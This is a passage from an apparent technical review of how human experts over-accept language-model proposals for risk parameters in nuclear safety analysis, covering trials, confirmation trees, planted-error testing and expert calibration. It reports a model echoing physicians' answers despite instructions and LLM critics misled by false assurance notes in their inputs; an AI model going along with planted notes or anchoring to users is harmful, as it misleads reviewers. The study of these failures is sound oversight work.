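*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) prompted much of the interest in making people think before they see an AI's answer. The study tested "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for measures, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that interrupt quick judgements. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

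Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. On the questions that the AI got wrong, the results were:

| Group | Identified the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

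When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers compared with immediate suggestions, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all questions, accuracy was almost the same, at 57 per cent with the forcing designs and 56 per cent with immediate suggestions.

Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs. The experiment therefore supports interrupting people in some way, but does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay. It also suggests that a recorded first answer is weak protection if people can freely replace it. Participants who answered first began without help, as the group without AI did, so if they ended up near the 27 per cent average, many must have abandoned a correct answer.

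People also tended to perform worse where the AI was wrong when they trusted or liked the system more. An organisation that chooses a review tool by asking its experts which one they prefer may therefore choose badly.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before starting their own analysis, while the other entered their answers before seeing the AI's. The system could also show both groups a comparison of the two sets of answers, with comments on each.

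| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements were significantly better than conventional resources, but order made no clear difference to the overall score. The 95 per cent interval ran from a 1.7-point advantage for seeing the AI's opinion second to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing it first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed one of three or four. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

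These results count against a general claim that people do better when they decide first. They are little help in judging over-acceptance, because Everett and colleagues did not deliberately give anyone wrong advice. Their AI also scored well above the unaided physicians, so physicians could improve just by following it more closely. Where the AI gave a second opinion, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8 per cent). A risk organisation would want to know whether the physicians followed bad advice in those 12 cases, and whether scores would have fallen in more cases if the physicians had seen the advice first.

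The order of answers also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3 per cent when the AI had. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to ignore the physician's answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway. An expert who types "I think *h* is about 0.01, what do you think?" may therefore get back a value close to 0.01 that looks like independent support. To prevent this, the language model should produce its value before the expert shares an estimate with it, or in a separate conversation.

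Instructions alone may not ensure that experts answer before they see the AI's answer. Six of the 43 physicians asked to answer first did not follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Software that withholds the AI's value until the expert has entered an estimate would be more reliable.

### Separate estimates with a tiebreaker

An organisation can go further and never show the AI's answer to the first expert. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call such a design a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and all errors are independent, the result is right with probability

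*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. With *p* at 0.85 and *q* at 0.90, the total is about 95 per cent, and 22 per cent of cases need a second person.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements from 10 earlier datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, bowel lesions and faked videos. The tree was more accurate than people given the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. For over-acceptance, the more important result is that the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

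The reason lies in how each design settled disagreements:

| Disagreement | People who received the advice | Tiebreaker who had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% adopted the AI's answer | 71% agreed with the AI |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% kept their own answer | 47% disagreed with the AI |

When AI advice contradicted their initial judgement, people tended to keep their original answer. This made them miss many correct answers but protected them when the AI was wrong. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI more often than not when it was wrong, apparently because the same cases mislead both people and AI systems. Keeping the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers prevents them from influencing each other, but they can still make the same mistakes.

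The tree's gains outweighed its losses because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Weighting the results by how often the AI was right or wrong gives a gain of about 8.0 points where it was right and a loss of 2.7 where it was wrong. People with advice would have been a better choice than the tree if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In the two-pump plant, entering 0.001 when *h* is 0.01 could easily do that much more harm than entering 0.01 when *h* is 0.001.

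The tree needs some changes before anyone uses it for numbers. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, but estimates of 0.01 and 0.001 may both be wrong, and a second expert who votes for the nearer one has not explained the difference. It would be more useful to collect that expert's own estimate first, then show them both sets of reasons and ask them to find out how long the crew takes. The tree also accepts every agreement without further checks, which is unwise for an important parameter if the expert and the language model have learned from the same handbook.

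### Ranges and assumptions

A reviewer who sees only a value of 0.001 has nothing to question except the number. Stein recommends prominently displaying an AI system's confidence, assumptions, sensitivity to inputs and known limits, and showing how close a result is to a decision threshold. The experimental evidence for parts of this proposal is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which a displayed confidence score helped people judge when to trust an AI. In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues told one group how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, and that group did no better than people who saw only an explanation.

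For risk parameters, a range from the language model can do harm, because a reviewer who believes one as narrow as 0.0005 to 0.002 will give the proposed value too much weight. Showing how *h* depends on an assumption is safer. Keeping the 0.0018 for the control and varying only the time in EMBRACE's formula gives:

| Time the crew needs, of the 25 minutes available | *h* before stress and recovery |
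|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.0018 |
| 8 minutes | 0.0022 |
| 11 minutes | 0.0097 |
| 14 minutes | 0.046 |

This table shows a reviewer what to ask the operators, and that 5 or 8 minutes makes little difference while 11 or 14 makes a large one. It also gives the reviewer no single number to anchor on, although a table that stopped at 8 minutes would be as misleading as a narrow range.

### Links to sources

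Stein also wants every AI-generated finding linked to the document, standard or factual claim behind it. Links save search time and help an organisation find errors that several values share. If twenty human error probabilities all come from one table for an older control room, reviewers can see this in a list of links but may never notice it when checking the values one at a time.

A link does not show whether the number belongs in this model, and the emissions workers mostly missed misapplied figures. A reviewer who follows a link to a table containing "5 minutes" may feel that the check is complete.

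Hildebrandt therefore proposes storing sources in a controlled library that labels each page by type and by status, such as authoritative, draft or superseded. A page from a method's handbook may define "time pressure", but it can't serve as evidence of how a particular plant's crews work. The software could use these labels to flag a response time that no plant record supports. Neither Stein nor Hildebrandt has tested whether links or labels reduce over-acceptance.

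### Explanations

As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation helps mainly when it makes a value easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and one in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task unaided. For *h*, the explanation "starting a standby pump is a simple, well-practised action" sounds reasonable but gives the reviewer nothing to look up. If the explanation is "crews needed 5 minutes in the March exercise", the reviewer can check it in a few minutes and may find that the exercise took place at another plant.

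Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Berger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across 16 experimental conditions with explanations, people were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong. Dermatologists who received explanations were no more accurate than those who received only the AI's answer, while the tiebreaker design raised accuracy by 3 points.

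Getting people to work with the explanation may matter more than the explanation itself. *First Impressions* cites a study on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. In a parameter review, the form could include questions about which assumption would change the value most and where the expert checked it. The explanation should also stay hidden until the expert has recorded an estimate, because a fluent argument for 0.001 can influence the expert even if they have not seen the number.

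### A second language model as critic

A language model can also criticise another model's proposal before a person reviews it. Hildebrandt suggests giving the critic narrow instructions, such as to list every claim about the plant that the supplied sources do not support. The critic would have to identify the entry it objects to and classify the problem as missing evidence, misuse of the method, an unsupported inference or an unresolved judgement. It can repeat this for hundreds of parameters, a task that would bore a human reviewer.

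Liu and Gao's experiments show how such a critic can fail. They asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and these lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check. The statement "the crew has ample time" is the same kind of assurance, so a critic might accept it too readily.

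Telling the language models to be sceptical did not reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed on new data. Liu and Gao had more success when they checked each note separately against the code and then showed the language model which notes were false. This raised one language model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, while a second gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. A critic for *h* should therefore get the procedure and a specific question, such as how many steps come before the pump start, rather than the whole argument for 0.001 and a request for comments.

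Checking against documents can't reveal what the documents omit. If the 11 minutes appear only in an exercise record that nobody supplied, both language models will miss them. Hildebrandt warns that critics built on the same language model share its blind spots, can create false confidence, and may raise persuasive objections that have no basis in the method.

Using a second language model as a critic can make the final result worse. Suppose that 10 per cent of proposed values are wrong, and that a critic working independently would miss 30 per cent of the errors. With 50 per cent dependence between the two models, the critic misses 65 per cent, so 6.5 per cent of all values are wrong but approved by the critic. Without a critic, a reviewer who misses 40 per cent of errors would accept wrong values amounting to 4 per cent of the total. If the critic's approval raises the reviewer's miss rate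 on the approved errors above about 62 per cent, more errors get through than without the critic, even if the reviewer corrects every error the critic flags.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results from a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. It also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families, an arrangement that resembles a panel of critics. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

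The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, and the score combines sound and faulty recommendations. Using different families of language models should reduce shared errors, perhaps by a lot for a well-documented medical mistake. It would help less with *h*, because all three models might rate 0.001 as reasonable for a simple control action with no information about this crew.

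Extra language models add some expense, though little compared with an expert's time. Bokov and colleagues cite a benchmark in which systems of cooperating medical AI agents used more than ten times as much text as a single language model and took more than twice as long, for moderate gains in accuracy. They also cite work in which pressure to reach consensus suppressed a correct minority view. If three critics disagree about *h*, the reviewer should see the disagreement and not just the average. Hildebrandt would use critics only at selected points, such as the definition of the event, the ratings of influencing factors and the inputs to the probability.

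### What it costs and where it is worth it

In the physicians' trial, judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion took little extra time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician judged first and 631 seconds when the AI's opinion came first, a difference that was not significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds, or 15 per cent, and became significant after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure. The physicians had all the facts in the written case, whereas an expert who estimates *h* independently may have to find exercise records and talk to operators.

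Suppose that a serial review takes half an hour per parameter, an independent estimate takes two hours, and half of the independent estimates lead to a disagreement that takes three more hours to investigate. For 400 parameters, serial review takes 200 hours and independent-first review takes 1,400. Using independent-first review for only the 40 most important parameters, and serial review for the rest, takes 320 hours. Stein similarly reserves independent assessment for findings that significantly affect safety, where the risk of an undetected error would justify the extra work.

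Parameters should be chosen for independent estimates first by their importance, measured with ranges that do not come from the language model. Independent estimates are also more valuable when data are scarce and when the answer depends on local conditions. The operator's error in the two-pump plant meets all three criteria. The backup pump matters about as much, but it has a record of five failures in 1,000 attempts, so a reviewer can check a proposed value against that record in minutes without first making an estimate.

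Organisations could also save their best experts' time by having a less experienced analyst make the first estimate and a senior one handle the disagreements. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a tiebreaker. The weakest third of participants were 17 points more accurate when a strong performer broke their ties than when they received AI advice themselves, but about one point less accurate when the tiebreaker was a weak performer.

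Finally, the expert has to know something about the parameter. In one of the datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right only 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This was the only task on which some groups with AI explanations outperformed the tiebreaker design. If no expert has watched crews start the backup pump or seen their times, another private estimate of *h* will add little, and a simulator exercise would be a better use of the hours.

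## Testing reviewers over time and assigning responsibility

Even in a well-designed review, people may check less after months of mostly correct values, and the accepted values look the same whether or not they were checked carefully. An organisation therefore needs to test its reviewers regularly and decide who is responsible for each accepted value. Most of the evidence on testing comes from airport security and expert elicitation, and most of the evidence on responsibility comes from laboratory tasks.

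### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that a test organiser puts into review material to measure how often reviewers find it. Many airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of prohibited items into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports each item. It also tells the screener the result immediately, which gives screeners feedback they rarely get from real threats.

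The projected items also make threats more common, which matters because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In laboratory searches, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. With realistic luggage images, the miss rate rose from 20 per cent to 46 per cent when targets became rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets too. These percentages do not apply to parameter reviews, which take much longer than X-ray inspections, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty values has a similar reason to stop looking early.

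Planting more errors of an easy kind may not solve this. In another laboratory search experiment, half of the images contained a target, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. People missed 11 per cent of the common kind and 52 per cent of the kind that appeared in only 1 per cent of images. Reviewers who are often tested with typing errors may likewise get good at finding them but still overlook a response time taken from the wrong plant.

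To test this in the two-pump plant, a coordinator could replace a settled value of *h* = 0.01 with 0.001, supported by a fluent explanation and a 5-minute response time from another plant. The exercise record showing 11 minutes stays in the file, so a careful reviewer can find the mistake. In other test items, the coordinator could give a pump the wrong failure mode, make a range too narrow, or leave out a way for the operator to fail. The test needs items with something left out because altered numbers alone do not test for omission errors. The coordinator keeps a sealed list of the changes and restores the correct values before anyone uses the risk model, so that the planted errors do not affect its results.

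Planted errors also have to look real. Projected threats in luggage vary widely in difficulty and sometimes look artificial. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that they may not look real enough to make screeners feel that threats are common. A reviewer who learns to recognise the coordinator's style could score well on the test and still miss the language model's own mistakes. It is safer to build test items from errors the language model has made and somebody has corrected, though this leaves out errors that nobody has found.

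Stein proposes blind tests with planted errors for AI-assisted nuclear reviews. No published trial of them with reviewers of risk parameters seems to exist.

### How much a test result proves

A reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors may still miss errors fairly often. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all *n* errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence:

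*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Planted errors, all found | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate as high as about one in seven. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, a reviewer has to find 59 planted errors without a miss, or 92 out of 93.

These numbers are hard to reach. If a reviewer checks 400 values a year and the coordinator plants errors in 2 per cent of them, that gives eight errors a year, so collecting 59 takes more than seven years. Planting errors in 15 per cent of the values would take only one year, but the reviewer would then meet errors much more often than in ordinary work and would probably catch a larger share. Pooling the results of eight reviewers also gives enough errors in a year, but the pooled result could look good even if one of the reviewers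 were poor.

Airports have the same difficulty with individual scores, even though their screeners see far more test items. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of items that represent what screeners must detect.

A change in a reviewer's score over time may also be due to chance. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors one year and 14 of 20 the next, the reviewer may have become complacent, but a drop at least that large would occur about 12 per cent of the time even if the reviewer's ability had not changed. A manager should therefore look at how the reviewer works before drawing conclusions.

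### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors a review has left behind. Suppose that a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 12 real ones. The reviewer has found 75 per cent of the planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to find, then

total real errors ≈ 12 / 0.75 = 16,

and about 4 remain in the risk model. With only 20 planted errors, the 75 per cent is itself uncertain. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent, which would leave between 1 and 12 real errors.

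Assuming that planted and real errors are equally hard to detect can cause a much larger mistake. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82 per cent of wrong digits but only 31 per cent of figures that broke the rules for what counts. If a coordinator plants only typing errors but the language model's real errors break those rules, the coordinator would estimate that about 3 real errors remain when the number is closer to 27. Coordinators should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, even though each rate then rests on fewer cases.

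The organisation can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same values separately and comparing what they find. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about 1 remains. This method assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are independent of those the other misses. If both find the obvious errors and neither knows about the crew's 11 minutes, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low.

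### Scoring estimates against known answers

A reviewer may be good at finding mistakes and still give poor estimates, or ranges that are much too narrow. Roger Cooke's classical model tests for this. An analyst asks experts "seed questions" whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, the experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analyst scores the experts on these answers and can give better performers more weight when combining their estimates of the unknown quantities.

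Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. With *M* seed questions, the analyst calculates

*D* = 2*M* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each interval and *p*ᵢ the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts gain little by making every range enormous. The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight.

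An organisation could give the same 20 seed questions to a reviewer and a language model, and then ask the reviewer again after showing them the language model's answers. These invented results show what it might learn:

| Source of the estimates | True values below the range | In its lower part | In its upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
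| Language model alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Reviewer after seeing the language model's answers | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The language model's ranges contain only half of the true values, although they should contain 90 per cent. The reviewer starts with reasonable ranges but narrows them after seeing the language model's, so the combined process is much worse calibrated than the reviewer alone. Testing the reviewer and the language model separately would not have revealed this.

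Small differences in the calibration score mean little. In Hanea and Nane's example with ten questions, two experts score 0.83 and 0.39, and both are considered well calibrated. Hanea and Nane suggest a threshold, often 0.05, below which an expert's calibration is doubtful.

In the pre-2006 studies that Hanea and Nane examined, 73 per cent of 322 experts fell below that threshold. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. This evidence comes from professional elicitations, so it applies more directly to risk analysts than the experiments with online workers do. It also gives reason not to treat a reviewer's seniority as proof of good judgement.

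Weighting experts by their scores seems to help. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. But these in-sample comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and test the result, which favours performance weighting. True out-of-sample tests are rarely possible. Hanea and Nane add that equal weights often do well for central estimates and that performance weights are more useful for expressing uncertainty.

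### Seed questions for risk parameters

Finding good seed questions may be the hardest part. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for an elicitation with up to 35 questions of interest, in the same format as those questions. They prefer seed questions that ask for predictions about the subject itself, such as figures from an official report due a month later. Using predictions is even more important for language models, because a model may have read any answer that is already public.

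Response times make better seeds than human error probabilities (HEPs) or counts of errors. Nobody knows the true value of an HEP, and the usual version of the classical model requires continuous quantities, which counts are not. An expert who expects one error in the next exercise, for example, has no sensible way to give a 5th percentile strictly between zero and one. Before a round of simulator exercises, the organisation could ask the reviewer and the language model how many minutes each crew will take to start the backup pump, and score their answers a week later. A good score would show that they can judge how long such actions take, but not that they can turn a time into a probability.

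The questions should come from several systems and, if possible, several plants. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows by simulation that the usual score penalises well-calibrated experts when seed questions are related to one another. For example, if all 20 questions concern one group of unusually slow crews, a reviewer's estimates may all be too low, which looks like overconfidence. The same simulations suggest that the resulting weights may still be useful, because badly calibrated experts can score even worse.

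Researchers have begun to apply such tests to language models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested them on rough estimation problems and found that their confidence intervals contained the answer less often than stated. The paper also proposes using known answers to correct the intervals. In a simple version, an analyst would widen all of a language model's intervals by the same factor until 90 per cent of the known answers fall inside. This corrects the intervals on average, but an individual interval may still miss badly if the language model has assumed the wrong plant. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the panellists in a structured risk elicitation and tests them partly on quantities with verifiable answers.

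Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weight language models by their performance on seed questions. They do not use Cooke's original score. In their main setting, a language model's weight is proportional to

exp(average of ln *q*),

where *q* is the probability it gave to the correct answer of each seed question. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 would receive 1.8 times the weight of one that gave each 0.5. The logarithm heavily penalises a confident mistake, since a *q* near zero pulls the average down sharply.

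On a difficult multiple-choice test, a panel of seven language models of mixed quality answered 87.8 per cent of questions correctly with this weighting and 83.8 per cent with equal weights. Under both schemes, 1.8 per cent of answers were wrong but held with more than 70 per cent confidence, compared with 5.0 per cent when the models voted. The best single model was slightly more accurate than the weighted panel, at 88.0 per cent, but made confident errors nearly twice as often. The questions had fixed options, so the results provide little evidence about probabilities as small as *h*.

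### Tracking reviewers between tests

Formal tests will be occasional, so Stein also wants organisations to track reviewers' ordinary work. Useful records could include how often reviewers accept a value, substantially change it or document a disagreement, and how deeply they verify the evidence. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of automation bias.

A fall in the share of values that reviewers change may also mean that the language model has improved. Suppose reviewers change 10 per cent of values one year and 4 per cent the next. If they still find as many planted errors as before, a better language model is a plausible explanation. If they find fewer, they are probably checking less. The organisation should also note when a supplier updates the language model, because an update can suddenly change the error rate even if the reviewers have not changed.

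A count of disagreements is easy to manipulate, even unintentionally. Reviewers who know that managers expect disagreement can change 0.010 to 0.011 and write a sentence about it. For *h*, a more informative record would include whether the reviewer opened the exercise file, the crew's time in that file, and how that time affected the final value. Stein recommends having auditors check whether such records are substantive or formulaic.

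Testing reviewers only when a tool is introduced would miss later changes in their performance. Siddique conjectures that an AI system's influence on engineers is strong while the system is new, weakens as they learn its limits, and may grow again as they become complacent. Nobody has tested this pattern in safety engineering, but if it is right, a test in the sixth month could measure reviewers when they are performing best.

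Stein also proposes periodic reviews without AI, so that analysts keep the skills they need to challenge it. In aviation, training that exposes people to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, though it does not remove it. Risk analysts could train in a comparable way by working out a value like *h* from the procedure, the exercise records and a conversation with operators. They can do this only if the organisation keeps the data, the traditional software and the manual procedures available.

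These exercises can also serve as an experiment if a coordinator randomly chooses which parameters analysts estimate without AI. The organisation can then compare the estimates made with and without AI to see whether the language model influenced them. Neither tracking nor AI-free exercises appear to have been tested with reviewers of risk parameters.

### Who answers for an accepted value

Test results are of little use if nobody has to act on them, and several people can pass on a wrong value because each assumes that someone else has checked it. Stein reports experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors when using automation. Merely following procedures did not protect them as well. In the researchers' 2000 study, accountability helped when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy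 of their decisions. A manager who holds reviewers accountable mainly for finishing on time should not expect the same benefit.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Stein also cites evidence that teams responded no better than individuals to problems that automation had failed to flag. These were laboratory tasks, and a risk review gives people more time to consult one another. Still, when three reviewers sign off on *h* = 0.001, the second and third may simply have trusted the first.

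Stein recommends that each accepted finding have a named reviewer responsible for its correctness. The record should show who exercised independent judgement and on what basis. For *h*, it could list one person's name, their first estimate, the evidence they consulted and the reason for the final value.

Naming one person as responsible can make an organisation's failure look like an individual's fault. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified them, killing three people. An analysis that Stein cites found unwarranted trust in the system's classifications, but traced it to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. A reviewer who has ten minutes for each parameter is in a comparable position, and putting their name on the form identifies someone to blame without improving the check.

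Making reviewers responsible for correctness is also too strict if taken literally. The reviewer who accepted 0.001 before a silent alarm came to light had used all the available evidence, so punishing them would only teach others to reject values defensively. It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible for using the evidence well, and managers responsible for giving them enough time and access. Stein's related point about culture is that requiring independent judgement is not enough if people who challenge the AI system suffer for the delay they cause.

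### What the rules require

Existing rules cover parts of this process. In the United States, a PRA that supports a regulatory decision normally goes through peer review against an industry standard, under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200. Reviewers who did not do the work examine the methods, the assumptions and a selection of the details, and record their findings. This provides some independence, but they do not recheck every number. If 5 of 400 parameters are wrong and reviewers examine 40 at random, they will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. In practice they look more closely at important parameters, which helps unless a parameter looks unimportant because its value is wrongly low.

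Other nuclear guidance addresses automation more directly. According to Stein, the NRC's guide to reviewing human factors in plant design, NUREG-0711, requires a reason for each automated function and evidence that operators can take over if the automation fails. A companion guide, NUREG-0700, covers the design of displays and controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance on AI discusses human factors, explainability and stricter treatment of riskier uses.

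Stein complains that this guidance covers how regulators should judge other organisations' systems but not how they should use AI in their own reviews. It also focuses on operations, where errors appear in real time, and barely covers reviewers whose habits change over months. An analyst could still apply its rule on automation to *h*, which would require the organisation to state what the language model does, what the reviewer must do independently, and how the work continues if the model is unavailable.

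Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the Act calls automation bias), and disregard or override their output. For remote biometric identification, two people must also generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for numbers in a risk model.

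Article 14 may not apply to those numbers. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A language model that suggests *h* to an analyst does not control or protect a plant, so it probably falls outside this category. The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. According to the *National Law Review* in July 2026, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

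Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and it did not stop some pilots in the simulator studies from obeying a false alert. An organisation could comply with Article 14 by training reviewers about this bias and still not know how many wrong values the reviewers accept.

### Qualifying the tool or the workflow

Under safety standards, developers have traditionally assessed whether a software tool is trustworthy enough for its purpose. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, bases this assessment on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error and how likely the development process is to prevent or detect it. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no further qualification. This is sensible for a compiler whose output is extensively tested. For a language model, a human reviewer may be the main means of detection, so the case for trusting the model depends on a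 detection rate that nobody has measured.

Siddique argues that organisations should qualify the whole workflow instead. Siddique criticises the annex on AI-based software tools in the draft technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 for treating outputs as correct or incorrect and then focusing on whether people can catch the errors. A plausible but incomplete hazard list can cast a competence shadow even though it contains no obvious malfunction. According to Siddique, the draft also assumes that every review is serial.

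Siddique adds that safety analysis lacks the fixed answers needed to test a tool properly. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be a minor hazard in a supervised factory and a critical one in the home of a person with dementia. Five experienced engineers may draw five different fault trees for the same system. Two FMEA tables can also look identical even if engineers thought carefully about one and quickly accepted the other. An assessor should therefore ask which arrangement the engineers used, whether the AI system was capable enough for it, and where each safety claim came from.

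The argument is weaker for parameters. A pump either starts or fails to start, so an organisation with good records can test how accurately a language model estimates the failure probability. These tests are also easy to repeat whenever the supplier releases a new version of the model. Small human error probabilities (HEPs) have no such records to test against, so Siddique's objection has more force there.

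A tool test estimates *e*, the language model's error rate, and a workflow test estimates *w*, the share of its errors that the reviewer accepts. Their product is the share of all values that are wrong and accepted. Suppose a new language model lowers *e* from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers come to trust it and *w* rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The share of wrong values in the risk model then rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent, although a tool test alone would show a large improvement.

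### The GAINE framework

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a way to plan both kinds of test. It divides a language model's life into data preparation, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, an organisation can ask whether the system is built correctly, whether it works as intended, and how it compares with alternatives. Each question has an automated evaluation and a human one, making 24 evaluations in all. A developer can choose among these according to the risk, so a minor update to an established system may need only a few.

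Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation necessary when no objective measure exists, when a wrong output could affect safety, or when someone wants to reuse a model in a new context. All three apply to a language model that proposes *h*. They also warn of "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer masks a language model's lack of knowledge.

MIRACLE is a small language model adapted to find and summarise documents in the NRC's public archive. Tests showed that automated scores do not always agree with human measures, so a system can pass the standard tests and still have shortcomings when people use it. This supports Siddique's case for looking beyond the tool, although summarising documents is different from estimating probabilities.

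GAINE names families of evaluations and does not yet specify measures or pass marks. The methods in this section could fill some of the gaps:

| Evaluation in GAINE | Possible test for a language model that proposes *h* |
|---|---|
| Automated readiness testing before deployment | Score its ranges on response times from exercises held after its training |
| User acceptance and workflow testing | Plant errors in a trial batch and count how many reviewers accept |
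| Human-in-the-loop comparative study | Compare experts who see its values with experts who do not |
| Periodic user workflow audit | Repeat the planted errors and inspect the reasons reviewers recorded |
| Long-term organisational impact assessment | Check whether analysts can still estimate *h* without it |

In most of GAINE's human evaluations, experts judge whether the language model's output is correct, complete or useful, and their judgement is the standard. An expert who accepts 0.001 for *h* without checking the crew's response time would therefore record a success for the language model. An organisation that uses GAINE should test its experts with planted errors or seed questions before it relies on their ratings, although Boring and colleagues do not propose these particular tests.
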